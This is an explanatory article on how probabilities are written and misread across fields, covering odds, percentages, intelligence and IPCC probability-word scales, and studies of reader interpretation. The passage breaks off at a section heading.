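# How AI assistants should express probabilities to readers with different numerical conventions

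## How the same probability is written in different fields

A probability is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how likely something is, and different fields write it in different ways. Doctors give patients percentages or counts such as "3 in 100 people", bookmakers quote odds, and intelligence analysts choose words from an official list. AI assistants answer people from all these fields, and a reader who learned one convention can easily misread another.

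Suppose a prime minister has just had heart surgery, and three people ask the same assistant whether he will be back in hospital within a month. The assistant estimates a 20% chance and tells each of them "unlikely, roughly 4 to 1". The prime minister himself takes "unlikely" to mean that he can stop worrying, and if pressed for a figure would say 5%. An American intelligence analyst looks up "unlikely" in her agency's table and finds a range of 20% to 45%. A bettor reads "4 to 1" as odds against and gets the intended 20%, but only because bettors usually quote odds that way. Someone who read it as odds in favour would get 80%.

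The intended probability is the figure that a writer's or model's statement is meant to convey, here 0.2. The received probability is the figure that a reader takes from the statement, which for the prime minister is 0.05. A reader has misread the statement if the two figures differ or if the reader is wrong about what the number is a probability of.

### Notations for 0.2

| Notation | 0.2 becomes | Meaning |
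|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 20% | 20 hundredths |
| Frequency | 20 in 100, or 1 in 5 | of 100 such cases, 20 turn out this way |
| Odds in favour | 1 to 4 | one chance for, four against |
| Odds against | 4 to 1 | four chances against, one for |
| Decimal price | 5.00 | a winning stake of 1 returns 5, stake included |
| American price | +400 | a winning stake of 100 earns a profit of 400 |
| Probability word | "unlikely" | varies with the reader and the official scale |

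Both prices give an implied probability of 0.2, the probability at which a bet would break even. A real bookmaker's price also includes a margin.

*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on how language models express doubt, points out that speakers treat multiples of five as round numbers, so "20%" often means something like "about a fifth". The American Academy of Family Physicians (2019) advises doctors against using the equivalent "1 in 5", on the grounds that patients identify with the single person and overestimate the risk.

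Probability words cause the most trouble because institutions' official scales, which assign a range of numbers to each word, disagree. *Words or Numbers?* (Bodenberger and Thommes, 2025) used the climate panel's scale in an experiment. On that scale, "unlikely" covers 0 to 33%. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested the format "very unlikely (05–20%)" on readers, using the American intelligence scale, where 0.2 is the upper limit of that band. In European medicine leaflets, Shaughnessy notes, "common" means 1% to 10%, so a side effect with a 20% chance is more than common, even though the same probability is "unlikely" on the climate scale.

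A word such as "unlikely" can still mislead readers when a number accompanies it, in what researchers call a combined format. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes a test that compared "unlikely", "20% chance", "unlikely [20% chance]" and "20% chance [unlikely]". It asked people which outcomes in a range fitted the description. When "unlikely" stood alone or came first, they tended to choose outcomes at the very end of the range or beyond it, ones that had never occurred. When the number came first, that tendency disappeared.

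Odds need a little arithmetic. They compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it does not, so for a probability *p*:

odds in favour = *p* / (1 − *p*)

*p* = odds in favour / (1 + odds in favour)

With *p* = 0.2, the first line gives 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, or 1 to 4. If the odds are given as two whole numbers, it is easier to divide by their sum. Odds of *a* to *b* in favour give a probability of *a* / (*a* + *b*), and odds of *a* to *b* against give *b* / (*a* + *b*). Odds and probability are nearly equal for rare events (1% is 1 to 99, or 0.0101), so people who deal mostly in small risks can confuse them without harm. The gap grows as events become more likely, and a probability of 90% corresponds to odds of 9.

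Some notation errors are common. Confusing "1 in 10", which is 10%, with "10 to 1 against", which is 1 in 11 or 9.1%, rarely matters. Leaving out the direction of the odds matters much more, because "3 to 2" means 60% if the odds are in favour and 40% if they are against, so the reader may back the wrong side. Differences in punctuation can cause even larger errors. Many European countries use a comma as the decimal mark and a point to separate thousands, the reverse of English usage. A German reader understands "1 in 2.500" as one in 2,500, or 0.04%, while an English reader who takes the point as a decimal gets 40%.

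Specialists also make mistakes in writing probabilities. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a primer for people who write decision aids for patients, includes a table of definitions with an example about bowel cancer. The table first gives the example in natural frequencies, which are counts of people that keep the base rate visible. Of 10,000 people, 30 have the cancer and 15 of those test positive, while 300 of the 9,970 without it also test positive, so 15 of the 315 people with a positive test have cancer. The next entry restates the example in percentages and gives the base rate as ".003%". The correct figure is 0.3%; the percent sign was added to the decimal 0.003. The answer printed below it, 4.8%, matches the original counts, but using the printed base rate would give about 0.05%. Readers can spot the mistake at once from the natural frequencies, which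 is a decent argument for giving them.

### Likelihood ratios

Readers often mistake a likelihood ratio for odds. It measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours one hypothesis over its rival:

likelihood ratio = probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true / probability of the evidence if the rival is true

To use it, a reader needs the odds on the hypothesis before the evidence came in (the prior odds). Multiplying gives the odds afterwards (the posterior odds):

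posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

In the bowel cancer example, a positive test is about 16.6 times as likely in someone with the cancer as in someone without it. Multiplying the prior odds of 30 to 9,970 by 16.6 gives odds of 15 to 300, which is 15 people out of 315, as before.

A likelihood ratio gives a probability only when combined with the prior odds. If a hypothesis began at odds of 1 to 4, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 brings it to even odds, or 50%. If it began at 1 to 999, the same evidence brings it to 4 to 999, or only about 0.4%. A reader who takes "four times more probable" to mean odds of 4 to 1 in favour will believe the probability is 80% in both cases. That figure would be correct only if the prior odds were even.

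### Accuracy, understanding, and a probability of what

When someone complains that an assistant's 20% was wrong, the estimate itself may have been poor. One surprising event cannot show this, since things with a 20% chance do happen. The usual test is calibration, which means that stated probabilities match how often the events occur, so about a fifth of all the events an assistant puts at 20% should happen. Alternatively, the estimate may have been fine, but the reader received a different number, as the prime minister did. The reader may also have the right number but apply it to the wrong reference class, the set of cases that the percentage is a share of. For example, a patient who hears of a 20% chance of nausea may expect to feel sick a fifth of the time, when the figure means that a fifth of patients feel sick at all.

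These failures are independent, but people often confuse them. Dhami and Mandel's 2022 review of the psychological research, *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers*, observes that accurate estimates still lead to poor decisions if they are miscommunicated. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) make the same point about language models in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*: perfectly accurate predictions may mislead users who interpret the words differently. Better calibration would not help the prime minister. The errors can also cancel. If a model puts a 20% risk at 30%, a reader who habitually discounts warnings may bring it back down to 20%, and a study that measured only the reader's final belief would count this as a success.

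People are poor judges of whether a message was understood. Dhami and Mandel cite work in which senders' and receivers' judgments of success were unrelated to actual success.

Chatbot users can interpret a bare percentage in several ways. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29 and showed them mock-ups of chatbot answers with a confidence figure of 85% or 30% underneath. Some took the percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. Several switched between interpretations during the interview. One participant believed that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again. The sample was too small to show how common each interpretation is.

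Professionals make the related mistake of confusing probability with confidence. Intelligence reports often pair a probability word with a confidence level (low, moderate or high), which describes how firm the basis for the judgment is. Lower confidence should widen the range around an estimate and leave its centre roughly unchanged. In experiments reported in *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence* (Irwin and Mandel, 2022), the confidence level moved the estimate more than it changed the width of the range, and analysts made this mistake just as lay readers did.

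### Who prefers words and who prefers numbers

If numbers travel better than words, one might expect people to use them. Mostly they do not, at least when they are the ones speaking. Erev and Cohen (1990), in *Verbal versus numerical probabilities*, described a "preference paradox": senders tend to prefer words, while receivers tend to prefer numbers. Three of their four basketball experts used words for 25 of 26 predictions. The same person can hold both preferences. In a 1993 study by Wallsten and colleagues, 45% of participants said they usually preferred to give their opinions in words, and 70% preferred to receive numbers. (45% is not a majority, and the paradox has perhaps grown a little in the retelling.)

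Later evidence suggests that speakers' preference for words over numbers is less fixed than it seemed. In *Do people really prefer verbal probabilities?*, Juanchich and Sirota let people phrase their uncertainty however they liked. In the first of three experiments, participants used words 83% of the time for gaps in their own knowledge, such as whether Reynes is a small French village, 75% of the time for what another person would choose to do, and 36% of the time for dice and cards. The overall share of words fell from 65% in that experiment to 55% in the second and 42% in the third, where every question came with a pie chart showing an exact probability and the differences between kinds of question nearly vanished. The coding was generous to numbers, since any mention of how many faces a die has could count as numerical, but the simplest reading is still that people use vague language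 largely because the information they have is vague.

Most family doctors say they describe the side effects of drugs in words, according to *Most family physicians report communicating the risks of adverse drug reactions* (Juanchich and Sirota, 2020). According to Dhami and Mandel, that preference weakens when the side effect is severe. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* describes speakers in medicine and intelligence as preferring numbers, but the family doctors' reports do not support this.

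Senders may also choose words over numbers to persuade or to avoid blame. *Numbers Tell, Words Sell* (Thaler, Toma and Wang, 2025) reports two experiments, one with the general public and one with academics writing to policymakers, in which an incentive to persuade raised the use of language over numbers by 25 to 29 percentage points. The persuasion worked. Words are unreliable protection against blame, though. Erev and Cohen's experts did not use them more often when listeners had money at stake on the forecast. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that forecasters who gave a low probability kept more credibility with a number if the event happened and with a word if it did not. For high probabilities, the format made no difference.

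Studies have found a preference for numbers more consistently among people receiving probabilities than among those giving them, with exceptions. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a systematic review, found that in 10 of 12 samples a majority wanted numbers, alone or with words. When both together was a separate option, between 18% and 54% chose it, so some of the apparent preference for numbers is a preference for having both. In one older study, 35% of patients preferred words and 32% preferred numbers. Most of Irwin and Mandel's lay readers preferred numbers, but their 41 intelligence analysts were about equally divided, even though most people in both groups thought numbers were more informative.

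A writer who decides to use numbers still has to choose a format. *Words and numbers* reports that 36% of journalism students chose percentages as their preferred way to communicate risk, compared with 18% of medical students. Both groups liked pictures best.

Readers may have a reason to want numbers even when they interpret words correctly. Bodenberger and Thommes gave 200 British participants lottery tickets worth 200 pence if they won, and asked each person for the lowest price at which they would sell. Some saw the chance of winning as a number, such as 75%, and others as a word, such as "likely". At medium and high chances, people who saw words asked for less than people who saw numbers. This held even among those who translated the word into the intended number, apparently because they could not be sure they had translated it correctly.

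Dhami and Mandel's review left open how AI, as a source of expert probabilities, would change what senders and receivers prefer. Interviews by Warren and colleagues provide limited early evidence about receivers. Most of the eight participants preferred percentages to labels such as "high confidence" because percentages seemed more exact. Some objected that a percentage was still vague unless the chatbot explained what the number measured and how it had been calculated.

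## "Likely" in intelligence reports

Intelligence analysts mostly write about things that other governments are trying to hide, so they are rarely certain about their important claims. They have argued about how to word that uncertainty since the 1950s, starting with one phrase in a report on Yugoslavia.

In March 1951 the American intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their joint judgment for senior officials, on the chances of an invasion of Yugoslavia that year. They concluded that an attack by the Soviet Union's satellites "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent sat on the board that approved the wording. A few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent recalled in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability* that he gave his own estimate as about 65 to 35 in favour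 of an attack. This jolted the chairman, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean odds "very considerably lower".

Kent then asked the other board members what odds of an attack they had meant by the phrase. The lowest answer was about 20 to 80 and the highest 80 to 20, with the rest in between. About twenty specialists had worked on the text before the board went over it together, and the heads of the agencies had reviewed it afterwards. Nobody had noticed that the board disagreed on whether an attack was more likely than not. Presumably the phrase survived because everyone could find their own view in it.

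The board members had different probabilities in mind when they issued the estimate, so the policy staff could not have received a single intended probability. Events could not settle whose reading was right either. No attack came in 1951, but an attack with a 65% chance fails to happen about a third of the time.

This was the twenty-ninth estimate Kent's office had produced, and he worried most that the board might have only seemed to agree on the earlier ones.

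### Kent's table and the "poets"

Kent and Max Foster, a lawyer on the board, set out to standardize the vocabulary. They first listed 11 phrases that seemed to express 11 degrees of probability and attached odds to each. They gave this up almost at once because their evidence could not support such fine distinctions and readers would not have picked them up from the words. Next, they started from the numbers and used only five grades of probability.

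| Phrase | Chance | Give or take |
|---|---|---|
| almost certain | 93% | about 6 points |
| probable | 75% | about 12 points |
| chances about even | 50% | about 10 points |
| probably not | 30% | about 10 points |
| almost certainly not | 7% | about 5 points |

The table has no phrase for a 15% chance, which falls between two grades. Kent treated "unlikely" as another way of writing "probably not", which is 30% in the table, but in his note to readers he explained that "unlikely" means about one chance in four. He gave the example that if analysts wrote that Castro was unlikely to try to shoot down an American U-2 spy plane, they would mean there was a 25% chance he would try.

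Kent left "possible" out of his table. He wanted to reserve the word for things that were neither certain nor impossible and whose odds nobody could estimate. He pointed out that in a race with ten horses, it is possible for any of them to win, even one with three legs. He therefore held that analysts must never modify the word. "Serious possibility" was a mistake because "serious" hints at odds, while "possibility" is meant to imply none.

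Kent also worried about writers using two expressions of probability together. If "we believe" and "likely" each stand for 75%, then "we believe it likely" ought to mean 75% of 75%, or about 56%. Writers almost never intend that. They add "we believe" out of modesty, and Kent would have counted only "likely".

Some colleagues liked the table enough to pin it to their office walls, and a few wanted it printed inside the back cover of every estimate. Others laughed at it or never looked at it. The people Kent called "poets" were determined opponents, and one accused him of trying to give language a "bogus precision". They wanted to go on writing "may well" and "distinctly possible" as people do in conversation. Kent thought such phrases let a writer suggest odds without having the evidence to state them. But he admitted that the poets had one very good argument, which was that many readers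 are poets too and will miss the meaning of a writer who has chosen every word from a table. He wrote that he deplored this and was not reconciled to it.

There were also practical obstacles. The list of accepted synonyms kept growing. "We believe" seems to have come from General Smith, the director of central intelligence, and no drafter was going to correct him. Even people who favoured fixed meanings disagreed about what they should be. Photo-interpreters, who identify objects in reconnaissance pictures, used "possible" for roughly what Kent called "probable", and "probable" for his "almost certain". Kent gave up on an agreed vocabulary and nagged his colleagues instead.

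He might have had more success with a smaller request, because people already agreed fairly well on what some of the words meant. In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark reported a survey from the same period in which 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers chose a number from 0 to 100, in tens, for each of 41 expressions. Wark counted a consensus when at least 70% of people came within 10 points of the most common answer. Analysts easily reached one on "likely", which 83% of them put close to 70, and on "unlikely", which 80% put close to 20. They did not reach one on "serious possibility", for which their answers formed two separate peaks.

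Policy officers generally gave lower numbers than analysts. For example, they most often put "highly likely" at 80, while analysts most often put it at 90. That fits Kent's story about the planning staff, but "serious possibility", the phrase at the centre of the story, was an exception. Policy officers most often put it at 70, and analysts at 60. The survey was informal, and Wark suspected that many people who disliked putting numbers on words had not returned the form. His test for consensus was also loose. Two readers who take "likely" to mean 60% and 80% both count as agreeing with the majority, although a 20-point difference would matter in many decisions.

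### The official scales

*Towards an Evidence-Based Approach to Communicating Uncertainty in Intelligence Analysis* (Dhami, 2018) describes a study by Friedman and Zeckhauser of 379 declassified American intelligence estimates from 1964 to 1994. Only 4% contained any numerical expression of uncertainty, and 18% gave no indication of how uncertain the forecast was. When other researchers asked 119 CIA analysts to list the probability phrases they used, the average analyst listed eight, but the group listed 170 different phrases.

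The United States and Britain adopted official scales in the mid-2000s, partly because of the faulty intelligence on Iraqi weapons before the 2003 invasion. The October 2002 American estimate on those weapons had given levels of confidence without explaining them, according to the National Intelligence University (NIU). In 2004 Congress required the agencies to evaluate how well their reports expressed uncertainty, and the first version of Intelligence Community Directive 203 followed in 2007.

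The present scale dates from the current version of *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies. Later amendments dealt with staff training and the role of an ombudsman and did not change the scale. ODNI's official list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still listed the directive as in force, under a notice that all such policies are under review.

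The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives the latest published version of Britain's "probability yardstick". The five-term NATO scale that researchers have tested comes from NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Intelligence Procedures* (2016). NATO replaced that edition with restricted ones in November 2021 and May 2022, so outsiders cannot tell whether the scale has changed.

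| United States, 2015 | NATO, 2016 | United Kingdom, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| almost certain: 95–99% | – | almost certain: 95% to under 100% |
| very likely: 80–95% | highly likely: over 90% | highly likely: 80–90% |
| likely: 55–80% | likely: 60–90% | likely or probable: 55–75% |
| roughly even chance: 45–55% | even chance: 40–60% | – |
| – | – | realistic possibility: 40% to under 50% |
| unlikely: 20–45% | unlikely: 10–40% | unlikely: 25–35% |
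| very unlikely: 5–20% | highly unlikely: under 10% | highly unlikely: 10–20% |
| almost no chance: 1–5% | – | remote chance: over 0% to 5% |

American analysts may also use a parallel set of words built on "probable" and "improbable". ODNI strongly discourages them from mixing the sets, and a report that does must carry a disclaimer. Analysts may not put a probability word and a confidence level in the same sentence, but Irwin and Mandel's experiments showed that readers still confuse probability with confidence.

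The American bands touch, so a chance of exactly 80% is both "likely" and "very likely". The British bands have gaps between them, which matter little if analysts estimate in steps of five points, except that there is no term for a chance of exactly 50%. The term for chances just below that is "realistic possibility", which Kent would have disliked because it has the same problem as "serious possibility". Defence Intelligence, the British military intelligence organisation, had to explain this term, among others, to the public when it began posting assessments of the war in Ukraine on Twitter.

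The ranges in these tables define words, not how unsure an analyst is about a particular event. One analyst who puts a coup at 57% and another who puts it at 78% will both write "likely", and if their reports add the range, both will print "(55–80%)". A reader can easily mistake that range for a margin of error calculated for this coup.

Analysts do not always follow the scales either. In *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a former American analyst who had written and edited thousands of assessments recalls that only a tiny percentage used the directive's framework. The former analyst says analysts often wrote "likely" and "unlikely" because this was more effective than giving specific percentages, and recalls a few debates about whether something was likely or very likely. The piece proposes replacing the seven bands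 with four, arguing that nobody can forecast human behaviour to within five percentage points. This is a little unfair to the directive, because its bands for "likely" and "unlikely" are 25 points wide and only the bands at the two ends are narrower than five. The former analyst also tried the four bands on ChatGPT, which rated a peace deal between Russia and Ukraine "Possible (30–50%)", using the combined format that few intelligence reports use.

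### Showing readers the scale

An official scale can get analysts to agree, but it helps readers only if they know what it contains. Wintle and colleagues tested the obvious ways of telling readers. They recruited 924 members of the public, just over half of them in Australia, and showed each person eight sentences from recent American intelligence reports, two for each of the terms "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" and "very likely". One was a forecast that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" continue to deteriorate. For every sentence, participants gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability they thought the analysts meant.

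The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. One saw the sentences with no guide. Another could click on a link to the full American scale. A third could hover over the probability word to see its range in a small box called a tooltip. The last group saw the range in brackets in the sentence. The main measure was how much each person's range overlapped with the official one.

| How readers saw the scale | Mean overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside the official range |
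|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 32% | 59% |
| Linked table | 39% | 64% |
| Tooltip | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

The link and the tooltip barely helped, and the main reason is that people did not use them. Only 47% of those with a link ever clicked on it, and on average they did so for two of the eight sentences. About the same share of the tooltip group, 46%, reported using the tooltip, for four or five sentences each. This was after some prompting: in a pilot, only 4 of 12 people had noticed that the tooltip existed, so the researchers added instructions pointing it out. Even among people who did use the guides, overlap rose only to 44% with the link and 49% with the tooltip. (Defence Intelligence had put its own yardstick in a separate infographic, which is closer to the linked table than to the brackets.)

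Readers who had the official range in front of them scored only 66%, partly because the measure penalises anyone who gives a narrower range. A reader who sees "likely (55–80%)" and answers 60% to 70% has understood the term but scores 40%. Best estimates do not have this problem, yet 18% of them still fell outside the range printed in the sentence.

People disagreed more about the negative words than the positive ones. Best estimates for "unlikely" and "very unlikely" had a standard deviation of about 21 points, compared with 13 for "likely" and "very likely". Wintle and colleagues suggest that a positive word directs attention to the event and the reasons it might happen, while a negative word directs attention away from the event without naming an alternative. They add that people may get less practice with unlikely events, because they tend to notice what happens more than what doesn't.

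Choosing better ranges would not remove the problem, because a scale that suits the average reader will still mislead the many who are 20 points away from the average, and those readers can't tell that they are. Dhami complained in 2018 that the American and British scales were not based on evidence about how people use the words. The UK government now describes its yardstick as informed by academic research and close to an average reader's understanding. In a further part of the study by Wintle and colleagues, 809 people gave numbers for all seven American terms without a sentence around them. On average, their answers matched the directive reasonably well, and almost perfectly for "roughly even chance". The match was poorer for "likely" and "unlikely", and people put "almost no chance" too high and "almost certainly" too low.

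The experiment measured whether people understood the intended probabilities. It did not test whether they believed them, or whether a busy minister would read the brackets as carefully as a study volunteer.

### Words, numbers or both

If readers do much better with the range printed beside the word than with the word alone, the word itself may add little. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, tested this by adding a group that saw only the range. They analysed answers from 1,202 adults in Canada and the United States. Participants first looked at NATO's scale and then read about 1,000 civilians displaced in a humanitarian crisis. Depending on the version, a senior analyst had judged it likely or unlikely that half would survive, or that half would die. Some participants read the word alone, some read the word with its range ("likely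 (namely, there is a 60%–90% chance)"), and some read only the range. All then estimated the probability the analyst had in mind.

| Format | Mean overlap with NATO's range | Best estimates inside NATO's range | Best estimates of 49–51% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 40% | 40% | 37% |
| Word and range | 72% | 69% | 9% |
| Range | 75% | 69% | 6% |

(Mandel and Irwin calculated overlap in a way that does not penalise narrow answers, so these percentages are not comparable with those of Wintle and colleagues.)

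Numbers alone did as well as words and numbers together on all three of the study's measures of agreement, with only small differences that were within the range of chance. Adding the word had no detectable benefit for conveying probability, and Mandel and Irwin question the usual advice to print both.

Among participants who saw only words, the median readings of "likely" and "unlikely" were both at or very near 50%, even though minutes earlier they had seen a table that put "likely" at 60–90% and "unlikely" at 10–40%. People who answered "fifty-fifty" account for much of this. Some people say 50% when they mean that they have no idea, and about 11% of those who saw only a word answered 50% and then gave a range of zero width around it, which almost nobody did in the other groups. Mandel and Irwin think these people may be unable to turn a probability word into a number at all, though they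 were no worse at arithmetic than the rest. Without the fifty-fifty answers, the medians for both words were within NATO's ranges, but readers of words still gave answers closer to the middle than readers of numbers did.

The public does not generally take "likely" to mean 50%. In the study by Wintle and colleagues, the average best estimate was 73% for "likely" and 29% for "unlikely", and more than half of the best estimates from people with no guide fell inside the official ranges. Wark's analysts also had no difficulty telling the words apart. The scenario may partly explain the answers near 50%. The analyst forecast that *half* of the civilians would live or die. For people who saw only a probability word, that was the only proportion in the sentence, and some may have used it to set the slider. People in the other groups read the same "half", but they also had a range to use. The comparison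 between formats still stands because everyone saw the same scenario, but the size of the gap may be partly due to that one word.

Readers could check the scale again before answering, and 55% of those who had seen the full version did so. Checking helped readers whose sentence gave the probability only in words, but they still did worse than those whose sentence included numbers.

Mandel and Irwin also gave some readers who were given words instead of numbers a version of NATO's table that listed only the five terms in order, without their numerical definitions. Mean overlap was 33% for this group and 40% for people who had seen the full table. The two versions did not differ reliably on best estimates. Seeing the numerical definitions first therefore helped readers only a little when they later met the word "likely" without a number.

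The numbers in this experiment were all wide ranges. A forecaster with a figure of 75% in mind can write "75%" or "about three in four", but neither study tested how well readers would understand a single figure like that.

### The objection that numbers look scientific

Officials usually defend words by saying that numbers would look more exact than the judgments behind them. The UK government justifies its yardstick this way, explaining that most intelligence judgments do not rest on quantitative data, so readers might take a figure such as 55% as overly precise. Canadian analysts made the same point to Barnes, who spent years trying to introduce numbers in their unit. Dhami lists it with two other reasons for their reluctance: they found it hard to see how anyone could calculate a number for such events, and they feared that managers would use the numbers to grade them, since a numerical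 forecast is easy to score.

Fear of being graded is an understandable reason for analysts to prefer words to numbers, but readers don't share that reason. Acting on that fear also conflicts with American policy, because ODNI asks analysts to write clearly enough for others to assess their accuracy.

The worry about false precision is more reasonable, since a forecast of "63%" suggests that somebody did a calculation, but forecasters can round or give a range. An agency with an official scale has also already accepted most of the case for using numbers. Once "likely" officially means 55–80%, an analyst who writes it has made a numerical claim. Omitting the figures doesn't make the claim more modest, and it hides the claim from readers who don't look up the scale. Moderately fine distinctions can also be meaningful. Wintle and colleagues cite evidence that forecasters of political events can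 reliably distinguish nine to twelve levels of probability, which is more than any of the official scales offers and about as many as Kent started with.

In Barnes's trial, which ran from 2004 to 2011, an intelligence unit put a number out of ten beside each probability word in its reports. For example, a country was "very unlikely (1/10)" to decide to launch an offensive war within six months. Analysts resisted at first, and objected particularly to percentages, which might suggest that someone had measured or calculated the result scientifically. Tenths were a sensible compromise, since readers are unlikely to mistake 1/10 for a scientific measurement. By Barnes's account, people got used to the numbers, which also drew more attention to analysts' judgments and showed more clearly how uncertain those judgments were.

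The trial lasted eight years, long enough to show that an intelligence unit can print numbers routinely. However, the evidence comes from the person who was promoting the change, and it concerns how analysts and their colleagues felt about the practice. It doesn't show whether readers took "1/10" to mean 10%, or whether they would have made worse decisions with the words alone.

Probability words also tend to imply advice, which is a drawback for intelligence services because they are supposed to inform policy without recommending it. In an experiment with a stock-market forecast, Collins and Mandel found that words conveyed an implied recommendation more clearly than a probability, while numbers did the opposite. They propose that experts give forecasts in numbers and argue for any advice separately.

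Kent had described a version of this problem in a footnote. A 30% chance of something grave is highly significant, and a government may want to prepare for it. But an analyst who followed Kent's table would have to call the event "improbable", and the reader would probably be less worried than the analyst. Kent thought there were many ways around the problem, all of which took a few more words, but he did not suggest writing "30%".

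## "Likely" in climate reports and across languages

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, publishes its reports in six languages. The thousands of scientists who write them use an official scale that matches words such as "likely" to ranges of probability. Intelligence analysts use a similar scale, but most of the IPCC's ranges overlap. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (Teigen, 2022) compares the IPCC's scale with that of the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which uses mostly the same words but with ranges that don't overlap.

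| Term | IPCC | EFSA |
|---|---|---|
| virtually certain (EFSA: almost certain) | 99–100% | 99–100% |
| extremely likely | 95–100% | 95–99% |
| very likely | 90–100% | 90–95% |
| likely | 66–100% | 66–90% |
| more likely than not | 50–100% | – |
| about as likely as not | 33–66% | 33–66% |
| unlikely | 0–33% | 10–33% |
| very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–10% |
| extremely unlikely | 0–5% | 1–5% |
| exceptionally unlikely (EFSA: almost impossible) | 0–1% | 0–1% |

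On the IPCC's scale, anything "very likely" is also "likely". Readers could not have known this from the 2007 report, because its table defined "likely" only as "> 66%". *Effective communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, Por and Broomell, 2012) points out that this leaves it unclear whether "likely" stops at 90%, where "very likely" begins, or extends to 100%. The IPCC's 2010 guidance to its authors set the upper limit at 100%. Budescu, Por and Broomell suspected that most people would find this confusing, but they had no data on it.

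They are probably right, because listeners expect a speaker to use the strongest word that fits. Someone who is 95% sure of rain and calls it "likely" has told the truth, but will leave most people thinking that rain is less than "very likely". Open ranges are useful when the evidence shows that a probability is at least two in three but not how much higher it is. "At least 66%" would express that more clearly than "likely".

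### Two estimates on five scales

Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 57% chance and another gives a different event an 85% chance. Each looks up the word for that probability on the US, British and NATO intelligence scales, and then on the two scales above.

| Scale | Range for "likely" | 57% | 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 55–80% | likely | very likely |
| United Kingdom | 55–75% | likely | highly likely |
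| NATO | 60–90% | even chance | likely |
| EFSA | 66–90% | about as likely as not | likely |
| IPCC | 66–100% | more likely than not | likely |

When a NATO document calls an event with an 85% probability "likely," an American analyst will take the word to mean 55% to 80%. A climate scientist will assume "likely" means at least 66%, even if the American analyst who wrote it meant 57%. Each reader has correctly applied an official scale, but the writer used a different one. The only probabilities that all five scales call "likely" are those between 66% and 75%.

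The IPCC's scale also has two phrases for 57%, "more likely than not" and "about as likely as not". The first suggests that the event will happen, and the second suggests a coin toss.

### How the public reads the IPCC's words

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, showed 13 sentences based on the 2007 report to 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community. For each sentence, participants gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the authors had in mind. One group saw only the sentences. A second also saw the IPCC's table and could reopen it at any time. A third saw the IPCC's own range printed beside each probability word, and a fourth saw a narrower range within it.

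| Word | IPCC's meaning in 2007 | Median reading, no range in the sentence | Median reading, range in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| very likely | over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| likely | over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| unlikely | under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| very unlikely | under 10% | 33% | 17% |

When the sentence gave no range, the median readings of "unlikely" and "very unlikely" were the same. A quarter of participants took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Printing the range reduced the share of best estimates outside the official range from 53% to 41%. Readers who saw narrower ranges also gave narrower ranges of their own. Budescu and colleagues therefore suggested that authors tighten the range when the evidence allows, so that it describes the particular finding as well as the word. For example, they could write "likely (80%–90%)" for one finding and "likely (66%–85%)" for another.

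The results for the negative words may partly reflect the test sentences. The researchers had reworded four of them to get enough examples, and one became "It is unlikely that there has not been significant anthropogenic warming" (man-made warming). A reader who loses track of one of those negatives will answer at the wrong end of the scale. However, the researchers found no systematic differences among sentences that used the same word, and only one of the three "very unlikely" sentences had a double negative. *Never Say “Not”* (Smithson, Budescu and colleagues, 2011) reanalysed the data and concluded that negative wording itself made people's judgments worse.

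Negative words may also affect what people think of the science. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) compared negative terms such as "unlikely" with positive ones such as "a small probability" in eight experiments with 4,150 people. When the term was negative, people thought that scientists agreed less about the outcome and had less evidence for it, even though both kinds of term stood for the same probability.

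The largest study, published in 2014, collected almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarised it for an IPCC meeting. Participants read eight sentences, either with the IPCC's table available separately or with the probability range printed beside each word. Wintle and colleagues report that people who had to click to see the table did so only one time in eight.

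| Word | Estimates matching the IPCC's meaning, separate table | Estimates matching, range in the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| very likely | 19% | 37% |
| likely | 38% | 48% |
| unlikely | 37% | 43% |
| very unlikely | 16% | 32% |

In every sample, people read the words as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Mother Jones' *It Is “Very Likely” That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014) gave the public's mean readings as 62% for "very likely" and 41% for "very unlikely". Careless answers explain part of this shift. If the right answer is above 90%, a reader can be too high by only a few points but too low by as many as 90, so careless answers pull the average towards the middle. A few careless readers would hardly move the median, which in the Illinois study was 86% for "very likely", close to the intended range. But the median for "very unlikely" was 33%, so carelessness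 cannot be the whole explanation.

### Why so many readers still miss

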